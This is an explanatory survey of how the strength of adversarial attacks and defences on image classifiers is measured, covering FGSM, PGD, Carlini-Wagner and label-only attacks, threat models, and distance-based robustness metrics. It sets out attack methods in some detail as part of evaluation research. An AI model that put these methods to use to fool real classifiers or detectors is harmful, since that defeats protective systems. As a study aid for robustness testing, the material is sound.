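# How to Measure the Strength of Adversarial Attacks and Defences

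## What an adversarial example is and what "strong" has been taken to mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. In the standard case, someone changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had named the object correctly now misnames it. An attack is a procedure that searches for such inputs. A defence is a change to the model or the system around it, intended to make attacks fail.

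Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters with a few well-chosen changes of wording. About ten years later, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small to see could fool deep networks for recognising objects, and coined the term "adversarial example". Papers have called examples, attacks and defences "strong" or "weak" ever since, often without saying what they mean. To compare two such claims, a reader must first work out which quantity each refers to.

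The condition about the correct answer can rule out adversarial examples entirely. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) made two classes of 100-by-100-pixel images. The left half was random noise in both classes, and the right half was black in one and white in the other. A linear classifier separated them perfectly. To push a black-sided image into the other class, one has to turn its right half grey and then white, and by then a person would relabel the image too. The classifier's new answer is then correct, so the altered image is not an adversarial example. Most work on photographs handles the condition indirectly, by limiting the size of the change and assuming that the correct label stays the same.

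### A classifier and a four-pixel image

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class it knows. A last step, the softmax function, turns the logits into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(zₖ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum is over all classes. The resulting probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

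Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels with values x = (0.8, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4), on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier has two classes, A and B, with logits z(A) = 3x₁ + x₂ and z(B) = 2x₃ + 2x₄. For this image the logits are 2.8 and 1.8, so the softmax function gives class A a probability of 0.73. Assume that A is the correct class and remains correct under modest changes of shade.

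An attacker can use the gradient to decide which way to move each pixel. The gradient is a list with one entry per pixel, each giving the rate at which some quantity, usually the loss, rises as that pixel gets brighter. The loss is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. For the four-pixel image, its gradient is about (−0.81, −0.27, +0.54, +0.54), so darkening the first two pixels and brightening the other two raises the loss, and the first pixel has the largest effect. A deep network requires much more arithmetic, but backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, produces the same kind of list quickly.

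The perturbation, δ, is the difference between the altered input and the original, and a norm measures its size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three widely used norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed (it is not strictly a norm, but the literature calls it one). The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

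In the example, class A leads by exactly one logit. Each of these perturbations uses up that lead and brings the image to the boundary between the classes:

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.125, −0.125, +0.125, +0.125) | 4 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| (−0.167, −0.056, +0.111, +0.111) | 4 | 0.236 | 0.167 |
| (−0.333, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The top row shows the smallest possible change under ℓ∞, the middle row under ℓ2 and the bottom row under ℓ0. The smallest change that works is only defined for a given norm, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best.

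### How three basic attacks search

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L is the loss, y is the correct label and ∇ₓL is the gradient. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign, so the perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of ε. On the four-pixel image, ε = 0.1 gives logits of 2.4 and 2.2, and the answer is still A. At ε = 0.15 they are 2.2 and 2.4, and the answer is B with a confidence of 0.55. No other perturbation of that ℓ∞ size raises the loss more here, because the logits are weighted sums of the pixels; Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about logistic regression. In a deep network the slope of the loss changes along the way, so a single step only approximates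 the most damaging perturbation. The method was designed for speed, and its perturbations are often larger than they need to be.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the one large step with many small ones:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

After each step of size α, the attacker recomputes the gradient so that the search can follow the curves in the loss. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. A run can still end on a local peak. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore started from random points within the permitted region to see how much the starting point mattered. They ran the attack 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The peaks were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. From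 this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which is why they call PGD the strongest attack of that kind. They accept that isolated higher peaks may exist.

The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget. The attacker picks a target class t and minimises a sum of two terms:

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(max{zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − zₜ(x′), −κ)

The first term keeps the altered image close to the original. The second falls as the target's logit gains on its highest rival, and stops falling once the target leads by κ. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to find the smallest c that still produced a success, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps per value of c. They compared seven versions of f. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, which earlier work usually used, and its perturbations were about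 three times as large as those from the best. Its gradient is tiny near the original image and then grows exponentially, so a c large enough to start the search soon becomes far too large.

That method suits the ℓ2 norm but needed adjusting for ℓ∞ and ℓ0. The ℓ∞ norm penalises only the largest change, so the search oscillates between two pixels. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, which they keep lowering. For ℓ0, they run the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until the attack fails.

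### Two different problems

FGSM and PGD are attempts at one problem, and the Carlini-Wagner attack is an attempt at another:

Fixed budget: maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Smallest perturbation: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model assigning x + δ to a wrong class

An attacker can look for the worst error possible within a fixed perturbation budget, or for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. For each image, the first approach shows whether the attack succeeds at that budget, and the second gives the distance between the original and altered images. In both cases, the altered image must remain a valid image.

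An image that needs a perturbation of size r is open to attack at any budget above r, so if the searches were perfect, a list of these distances would give the share of errors at every budget. Attacks with a fixed budget can also be used to estimate distances. When Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with FGSM, they ran FGSM at many values of ε and kept the smallest that succeeded. Real searches are imperfect, though, and the two problems produce different examples even when both succeed. With a budget of 0.3, the worst perturbation of the four-pixel image makes the classifier label it B with a confidence of 0.80, while the smallest perturbation takes it only to the boundary, where the confidence is barely above 0.50.

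Biggio and Roli think that the fixed-budget problem is the right one for judging security, because an attacker who may change an input by a certain amount has no reason to stop at the boundary. They call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They add that minimal perturbations support only a statement about the average change needed, whereas a test at a fixed budget shows that accuracy falls by no more than some amount if the change stays below ε. This is a fair complaint against a paper that reports only a mean distance, but a much weaker one against a paper that reports the whole distribution, for the reason just given. The worst-case statement holds only if the attack used in the test found the worst case.

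The split comes from the two groups' different aims. Biggio's group was trying to get malicious files and messages past detectors, where the attacker wants to be well clear of the decision boundary. Szegedy's group wanted to see which features deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. They expected these changes to be large and meaningful, and were surprised when they weren't. Both groups produced what are now called adversarial examples, but they passed on different ideas of what a good one is.

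### Strong example, strong attack, strong defence

The word "strong" is also used of examples, attacks and defences. An example is one altered input, so its strength has to be a property of that input, usually in relation to one or more models. An attack is a procedure, and judging it takes many inputs and a stated budget. Calling a defence strong makes a claim about every attack within some limits, including those nobody has tried yet. As Carlini and Wagner explain, running an attack can only put an upper bound on a model's robustness, and the bound is of little use if the attack often fails, since a poor attack makes even a weak defence look strong.

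A strong attack can produce weak examples. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls the Carlini-Wagner attack "very strong" because it succeeds more often than its predecessors and with less distortion. But Carlini and Wagner normally set κ to zero, so the search can stop as soon as the target class's score equals the highest score among the other classes. Examples made this way are weak by one of the most common standards, the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

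Early results from Goodfellow and colleagues show the same gap. They ran FGSM at ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deeper kind of model, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The attack succeeded more often against the simple classifier, but the typical example was "stronger" against the deeper one if strength means confidence, so neither the error rate nor the confidence can be taken as the strength of FGSM.

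### The rival usages

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) wrote in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading for Evaluating the Strength of Adversarial Examples* that "no clear definition currently exists" of a strong or a weak example. That was very nearly right. Tanay and Griffin had published a formula for adversarial strength two years before, but it scores only examples that affect a whole class of images, and only under a linear classifier. Mądry and colleagues had also described strong examples, in passing, as those that fool a model with high confidence while needing only a small perturbation. This is a natural description, but it can't rank two examples when the one with higher confidence also has the larger perturbation, which is often the case. On the four-pixel image, FGSM reaches a confidence of 0.55 at ε = 0.15 and 0.80 at ε = 0.3, and the description gives no rate at which to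 trade confidence against size. The only way to avoid this problem is to fix a budget and treat every perturbation within it as equally small.

"Strong" still had no standard definition by 2020. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) use "perturbation strength" to mean ε, but they also call PGD a strong attack, which refers to how well it searches rather than to ε. In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) rate the strength of attacks and defences separately, from one to three stars. The Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD get three stars and FGSM gets one; among the defences, training on PGD examples gets three. These ratings apply to methods, so they don't provide a way to score a single example. Someone may have proposed a good definition since 2020, but with any given paper the safest course is to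 ignore the adjective and find out what the authors measured.

Researchers often measure an adversarial example's strength by the model's confidence. Ozbulak and colleagues report that an example is usually considered strong if the model it was made on assigns the wrong class a high probability. They reject this definition, arguing that the softmax output hides differences that the logits reveal. Carlini and Wagner use a similar idea when they write that κ serves to "control the strength of adversarial examples", although κ is a margin between logits, not a probability.

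A separate meaning of strength is success on other models. An adversarial example made on one model often works on another, a property called transferability. Ozbulak and colleagues offer it as "one way to measure" strength while conceding that no criterion is perfect. An attacker who cannot inspect the target model cares about transfer, not about a substitute model's confidence. Carlini and Wagner found that raising κ made examples transfer more often, so the two meanings of strength can agree, but that is an experimental finding about one attack.

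Carlini and Wagner, on the other hand, use "stronger attacks" to mean attacks that succeed against a defence that stopped earlier ones. They targeted defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attacks succeeded on every image. Strength in this sense is relative to a particular defence and to earlier attacks, so an unchanged attack can stop counting as strong.

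The two remaining usages both relate strength to the size of the change, but in opposite directions. For Biggio and Roli, attack strength is the maximum perturbation the attacker may apply, so a larger limit means a stronger attack. They recommend testing a model at a range of strengths to see how quickly its accuracy falls. Song, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *MAT*, use the term the same way. They trained copies of a small network on digits perturbed at "adversarial strengths" of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and found that each copy was most robust to attacks of about the strength it had trained on. Tanay and Griffin instead call adversarial examples stronger when the change is smaller. In the procedure they start from, the experimenter raises ε until 99% of the images are misclassified, and the examples are more "impressive" or "strong" if this happens at a smaller ε.

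The same two results can therefore be ranked in either order. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the classification made by GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Against logistic regression on handwritten digits they used ε = 0.25, and the changes were easy to see. By Biggio and Roli's convention, the attack on the digits is much stronger. Tanay and Griffin conclude from the same two cases that linear models seem to suffer from a weaker type of adversarial example than deep networks do.

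Biggio and Roli describe what the attacker is allowed, which the tester chooses before the test, while Tanay and Griffin describe what the attacker turned out to need, which is a result. They don't disagree about any fact. The confusion arises because both quantities are written ε and called strength, so "a stronger perturbation" may mean that the tester allowed the attacker more or that the model was more fragile.

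| Usage | What gets called strong | "Stronger" means | Who uses or reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | An example | Higher probability, or a larger lead in logits, for the wrong class | Ozbulak and colleagues; Carlini and Wagner |
| Small perturbation | An example, or the examples affecting a class | Less change to the input | Tanay and Griffin |
| Large permitted perturbation | An attack at a given setting | A larger budget ε | Biggio and Roli; Song and colleagues; Cornelius and colleagues |
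| Success on other models | An example | More models get it wrong | Ozbulak and colleagues |
| Success against defences | An attack | It works where earlier attacks failed | Carlini and Wagner |

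## Deciding what the attacker may do and what counts as success

In all five usages, the figure, whether a confidence, a distance or a success rate, depends on the attacker's aims and powers. Different powers can change it more than tenfold. The threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can swap the picture for another.

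A threat model makes a claim about a defence specific enough to be disproved. If the designers say that their defence withstands ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, a critic can disprove this by finding an adversarial example within that limit. An example with a tiny ℓ∞ size but an ℓ2 size of 3 would not disprove it, though it may suggest that the defence is of little practical use.

### The parts of a threat model

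An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand. In some applications, only one kind of error helps the attacker. People who write malware want a detector to classify malicious programs as harmless and gain nothing when it flags harmless programs as malicious, so the detector's overall error rate is a poor guide to its strength against them.

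*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) distinguishes four levels of attacker access. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture, parameters and gradients. In the three black-box settings, the attacker either sees the model's scores, sees only its labels, or never interacts with it and makes adversarial examples on a substitute model instead.

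Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, whatever the setting. This rule comes from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. Designers may keep a small secret, as with an encryption key, if they can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

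The remaining choices are the permitted changes and the number of queries, meaning inputs the attacker may submit to the model. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) shows how much these choices matter, using an attack that needs only the model's labels. The attacker starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it in a straight line towards the original until the label is about to flip back. The attacker then submits many slightly different copies, uses their labels to estimate which direction leads further into the wrong class, takes a step that way and repeats the process. The altered image gets closer to the original as the attacker makes more queries.

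The table shows the median ℓ∞ distance for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The target was an ordinary deep network, and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Attacker's goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| A chosen wrong class | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.010 |

Suppose a tester calls an attack strong if it succeeds on at least half of the images while changing each pixel by at most 8/255 (about 0.031), a common limit for CIFAR-10. With 1,000 queries, the attack passes if any wrong class counts as success but fails badly if the attacker needs a particular one. With 5,000 queries, the targeted attack just passes too, but it fails if the tester halves the pixel limit to 4/255 (about 0.016).

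The attacker's knowledge of the model matters in the same way. An earlier gradient attack with full access to the model reached an average distance of 0.014 for chosen target classes, which would count as success even under the halved distance budget. The label-only attack needed between 5,000 and 10,000 queries to do about as well. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the targeted label-only attack still produced larger distances than the full-access attack after 25,000 queries.

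Testers also differ over which images to count. Some attack only images that the model already classified correctly, while others count every image that ends up misclassified. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a review of what attackers know, point out that counting every misclassified image makes attacks on inaccurate models look stronger than they are. On five defended ImageNet networks, one full-access attack produced an average error rate of 68.5%, but the networks already misclassified 39.3% of the unaltered images. They propose squaring both rates and taking the difference, which gives about 0.31. This doesn't really solve the problem, because an attack that added the same 29 points to the error of a flawless model would score only 0.09. It is simpler to report both error rates.

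### Which knowledge helps the attacker most

Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort an attacker's information into four kinds: information about the model, its training data, its training procedure and any added defence. Within each kind, they rank one piece of information above another only if an attacker could work out the second from the first. Parameters therefore rank above scores, and scores above labels. The scheme does not rank, say, having the training data against being able to query the model, so it does not always show which of two attackers is more powerful.

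They then gathered 83 attack papers from 2022 onwards, kept 20, and compared the published success rates. Against undefended ImageNet networks, attackers with full access caused errors on 96% to 100% of images. An attack that used only the model's scores reached 98.5%, and one that used only its predicted labels reached 99.5%. Access to the target model therefore helped most, even when attackers could see only its outputs. Attackers without access had to rely on substitute models. Three of the four such attacks used the target's training data and training procedure and reached between 72% and 93%, while the fourth reached 19%.

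An attacker who works through a substitute model seems to benefit most from having the target's training data. On CIFAR-10, a substitute attack with that data reached 93%, while one with unrelated data reached 47%. The comparison is loose because the second attack targeted a custom-built network, and budgets and norms vary across the reviewed papers.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum also suggest that attacking through a substitute may be easier than people had thought, but this seems right only for undefended models. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet models with a budget of 4/255. The success rate of LGV, one of the best substitute attacks, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was a defended model from 2020. Full access makes a large difference. Against a network from the same 2020 work, a full-access attack listed by Fenaux and Kerschbaum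 raised the error rate from 36% to 65%. A defence that stops substitute attacks may therefore still be weak. The reverse inference is safer, since Djilani and colleagues found that models built to withstand full-access attacks also held up well against black-box ones.

### Do small perturbations describe a real attacker?

Most research on defences gives the attacker a random test image and a small budget in some norm. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty papers that use these rules and asked who would actually be bound by them. They set out five kinds of restriction and looked for a real case of each:

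| What the attacker may submit | Real or plausible case |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Pirating a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise to get past face recognition while guards watch |
| Any input that carries a required payload | Spam and malware |
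| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

An attacker can often succeed with an obvious change, even when a subtler one would help. People who pirate a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Someone who wanted to make self-driving cars crash could put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, which would be easier than the subtle alteration that papers on defences often mention.

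Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then known for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. When the attacker could change the background pixels freely but not the digit, the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the model, with a median of six queries and no knowledge of how it worked. An attacker can also submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary images.

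Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-norm threat model is "highly limited". They defend it as a precise problem on which researchers can make progress, and argue that a model which fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. The argument is sound when the wider threat model includes the narrow one, because an attacker who may change an image in any way that keeps its content may also make a small change to it. But the narrow test usually gives the attacker full access to the model and control over every pixel. A model that fails it may still withstand an attacker with much less access and control, such as someone uploading pictures to a website that bans offenders on the first attempt.

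Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Position* that resistance to small perturbations is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and that the problem remains largely unsolved. That seems the right way to use the test, with the exception just given. A bad result is strong evidence against a defence, but a good result shows only that the defence withstands small perturbations.

This does not answer the complaint about ordinary errors. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared defended CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found the defended models on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The most robust defended model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5% for the best undefended model, so the test set attack works on about one image in 16 instead of one in 200.

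In a dissenting passage of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow replies that for security it matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily and repeat them. He would weight accuracy with and without an attacker by how often he expects attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack. If the undefended model gets nothing right under attack, this model makes fewer errors overall once attacks exceed about 7% of inputs. That calculation assumes that attackers stay within the budget, which Gilmer and colleagues doubt.

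### When the correct answer changes

A perturbation budget is meant to keep the correct label the same, but changes within the budget can still alter it, and a model that sticks to the old label is then wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to turn each of 100 MNIST digits into a different digit without exceeding the budget. Their program looked for the nearest digit of another class, after small shifts and rotations, and used it to guide the changes. They counted a success only if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded on 21% of the images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and on 37% with a budget of 0.4. Changes made by hand succeeded on 88% at the larger budget.

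They then gave the altered digits to a model with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. The certificate covered 87% of test digits at a budget of 0.4. The model's answers matched the human labels on only 60% of the digits altered by the program and 12% of those altered by hand, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof was correct, but the model's answer stayed the same on images where it should have changed.

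A better choice of budget does not remove the difficulty. Every image has a smallest change that would make it actually belong to another class. If the budget is above that size, a model can score better by ignoring a real difference, and if it is below, the model can still fail on larger changes that a person would ignore, such as a shift of the whole picture by one pixel. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

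Even at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a smaller budget than those used on MNIST, an attack can change an image so much that its original class is hard to recognise. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that set a record of 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to name what each of those images showed. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 of the images invalid.

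About 39% of the invalid images, or roughly 280, were deceptive, meaning that most of the people saw the same wrong class that the model predicted. These images had clearly changed class, but the rest showed no clear object and may have no correct answer.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%. They tested people on 2,629 of the altered images and assumed that people would have named the other 7,371 correctly. The estimate is rough because it comes from only three people, all members of the research team, and because not all of their errors were due to the attack. They got about 64% of the 2,629 images right, which was 25% lower than their score on the unaltered versions, so they must have misnamed more than a tenth of the unaltered versions too.

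100% robust accuracy is the wrong target on this benchmark, because a model would have to give the original label to every image within the budget, including those that people see as something else. Human performance appears to be nearer 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues separately estimated a similar ceiling by extrapolating from models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. They estimate that reaching that ceiling with current methods would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

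Invalid images explain only part of the model's shortfall from 100%. The other 1,902 images that fooled it were valid, and excluding the invalid ones raises its robust accuracy only from 73.71% to 79.49%. Robust accuracy has improved little since then. In July 2026 Bunzel gave the highest figure on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, as 75.28%, about 15 points below the human estimate. That entry uses a network of the same design as the one in the human study, adjusted after training by the method of *MeanSparse* (2024).

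## Measuring strength by the size of the change

A tester who doesn't want to fix a budget can instead measure the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image. This gives a measurement even for a single image. The smallest change is easy to find for a linear classifier but very hard to find for a deep network.

### Distance to the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs on which the two highest-scoring classes tie. The smallest perturbation that fools the model only just reaches the boundary, so its size is the distance from the image to the boundary in the tester's chosen norm.

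For a linear classifier this distance has a formula. In the four-pixel example, class A's lead over class B is

g(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − 2x₄ = w · x, where w = (3, 1, −2, −2)

The original image has a lead of 1. A perturbation δ changes the lead by w · δ, so the attacker needs w · δ = −1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w · δ cannot exceed ‖w‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂, and therefore

‖δ‖₂ ≥ g(x) / ‖w‖₂ = 1/√18 ≈ 0.236

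Only a perturbation that points directly against w reaches this limit. It is δ = −g(x)w/‖w‖₂², the smallest ℓ2 change given earlier for this image. Under ℓ∞, every pixel may move by the same amount, and together they can change the lead by at most that amount times 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8. The ℓ∞ distance is therefore 1/8, or 0.125. Doubling all the weights would double the lead but leave both distances unchanged, so a large lead in logits does not by itself mean the boundary is far away.

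A deep network's boundary is curved, and no such formula gives the distance to it. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. For these networks, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete. No known algorithm can do this quickly in every case, so testers usually run an attack and record the size of the change it needed.

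### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An attack may miss the nearest adversarial example, so the distance it finds is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. If the attack finds no adversarial example, it gives no bound.

On very small networks, researchers can measure how close an attack comes to the smallest change that would work. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a solver that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that there is none. By repeatedly narrowing the range, they located the true minimum to within 0.001. They tested ten handwritten digits, each with nine wrong target classes, on a network with fewer than 100 hidden units. Under ℓ∞ the solver finished 38 of the 90 searches. On those 38, the average distance was 0.042 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.038 for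 the true minimum.

Some errors were much larger than the average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. A small first step towards the true nearest example corrected this, but an attacker who doesn't already know that example can't easily take that step, and random first steps did not help much.

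Running several attacks and keeping the nearest result seems to work better. Marro and Lombardi pooled six attacks and random noise on 18 small networks, using about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The pooled distances were on average 4.1% too long on MNIST and 2.2% too long on CIFAR-10. This is encouraging, but the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 ones classified only 32% to 56% of ordinary images correctly. Nobody can run the same check on a large modern network. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that attacks at the time sometimes drastically overestimated the distance.

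A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a certificate gives a lower bound, but the two can be far apart. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), certified distances for most of the MNIST networks were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances PGD found.

### Adversarial frequency and severity

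A test on thousands of images produces thousands of distances, and comparing two models requires some way to summarise them. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, proposed two statistics. Let ρ(x) be the ℓ∞ distance from image x to the nearest adversarial example:

Adversarial frequency: φ(ε) = P[ρ(x) ≤ ε]

Adversarial severity: μ(ε) = E[ρ(x) | ρ(x) ≤ ε]

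Frequency is the share of images that have an adversarial example within ε. Severity is the average distance among only those images. The name "severity" is confusing because a smaller value is worse, since it means the vulnerable images need less change.

The two statistics can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. Bastani and colleagues trained a network on MNIST and then trained it further on adversarial examples. With ε set to 20 on the 0–255 pixel scale, they measured:

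| Network | Frequency | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.15% | 12.4 |
| After two rounds of further training | 5.03% | 11.7 |

The further training improved the frequency but worsened the severity. A flaw in the definition of severity can cause this disagreement on its own. Suppose that three of ten images have distances of 6, 18 and 18, and the other seven are beyond 20. A defence then increases the two distances of 18 to 25 and changes nothing else. Frequency falls from 30% to 10%, as it should. Severity goes from 14 to 6, which counts as much worse, although no image has become easier to attack.

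Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important than severity and suggest using severity to separate models with similar frequencies, which limits the problem. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses the name "severity" for a different quantity, the average distance over all images with no cut-off at ε. That average would rise in the ten-image example, so a reader has to check which version a paper uses. Plotting the share of images below each distance, as Bastani and colleagues also do, is safer. The plot shows the frequency at every ε and is closely related to the security evaluation curve.

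Errors in the distances carry over into whichever summary a tester picks. On the original MNIST network, again with ε at 20, FGSM found an adversarial example for one test digit in 10,000. An older optimisation method found them for 1.32% of the digits, and Bastani and colleagues' own method for 7.15%. Their method relies on a ReLU network being exactly linear in a small region around each image. It can find the nearest point within that region on the boundary with the runner-up class, but it ignores everything outside the region, so even 7.15% may be too low.

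A weak attack can also make a defence look useful when it is not. When Bastani and colleagues retrained the network on examples from the older method, that method's estimate of the frequency fell by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%. Their own method's estimate fell only from 7.15% to 6.97%, because the network had learned to resist only the older method's way of searching.

### Tanay and Griffin's definition

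The distance between the original and altered images does not show whether the altered image still belongs to its original class. Tanay and Griffin account for this in their formula for strength by comparing the altered image with the class the model assigns to it.

They consider two classes of images, I and J, and a flat boundary between them. The vector c is perpendicular to the boundary and has length 1. The signed distance of an image from the boundary is d(x) = x · c + c₀, which is negative on I's side and positive on J's side. The mirror image of x is

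m(x) = x − 2d(x)c

This is the reflection of x in the boundary, the nearest image with an equal and opposite score. By their strict condition, a boundary has no adversarial examples if reflecting all the images of I gives exactly the images of J, and vice versa. Their half-black and half-white images satisfy this condition because reflection turns the black half white.

For real data the condition almost never holds, so they measure how badly it fails, using the mean image of each class, i and j:

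s = arctan(‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖)

Strength is the arctangent of a ratio of two distances, which keeps the value between 0 and 90 degrees. The denominator is the distance that the mean image of I has to move to reach the opposite score. The numerator is the distance between the moved image and the mean image of J. Strength is high if a short move is enough and the moved image is still far from the mean image of J.

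Suppose the means are i = (−1, 0) and j = (1, 0), and the boundary passes through the origin. If its perpendicular c points straight from i to j, the mirror image of i is j itself and the strength is zero. Now tilt c by 60 degrees:

1. The perpendicular is c = (cos 60°, sin 60°) = (0.5, 0.866).
2. The signed distance of i is −1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.866 = −0.5.
3. The mirror image is m(i) = (−1, 0) + 1 × (0.5, 0.866) = (−0.5, 0.866).
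4. The distance from i to m(i) is 1, and the distance from j to m(i) is √(1.5² + 0.866²) = √3.
5. The strength is s = arctan(√3) = 60°.

The strength equals the tilt for any angle θ below 90 degrees. The mirror image is then (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), the two distances are 2 cos θ and 2 sin θ, and their ratio is tan θ.

The result depends on the boundary passing through the midpoint between the means. If the boundary lies closer to i, the examples affecting class I become stronger even without tilt.

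### How a classifier can be accurate and fragile

The boundary can tilt without reducing accuracy. Suppose the data vary widely along the line between the class means and hardly at all in some other direction. A boundary that tilts towards that other direction still separates almost all of the real images, because none lie far enough out in that direction for the tilt to matter. But an attacker can move an image in that direction and reach the boundary with a small change.

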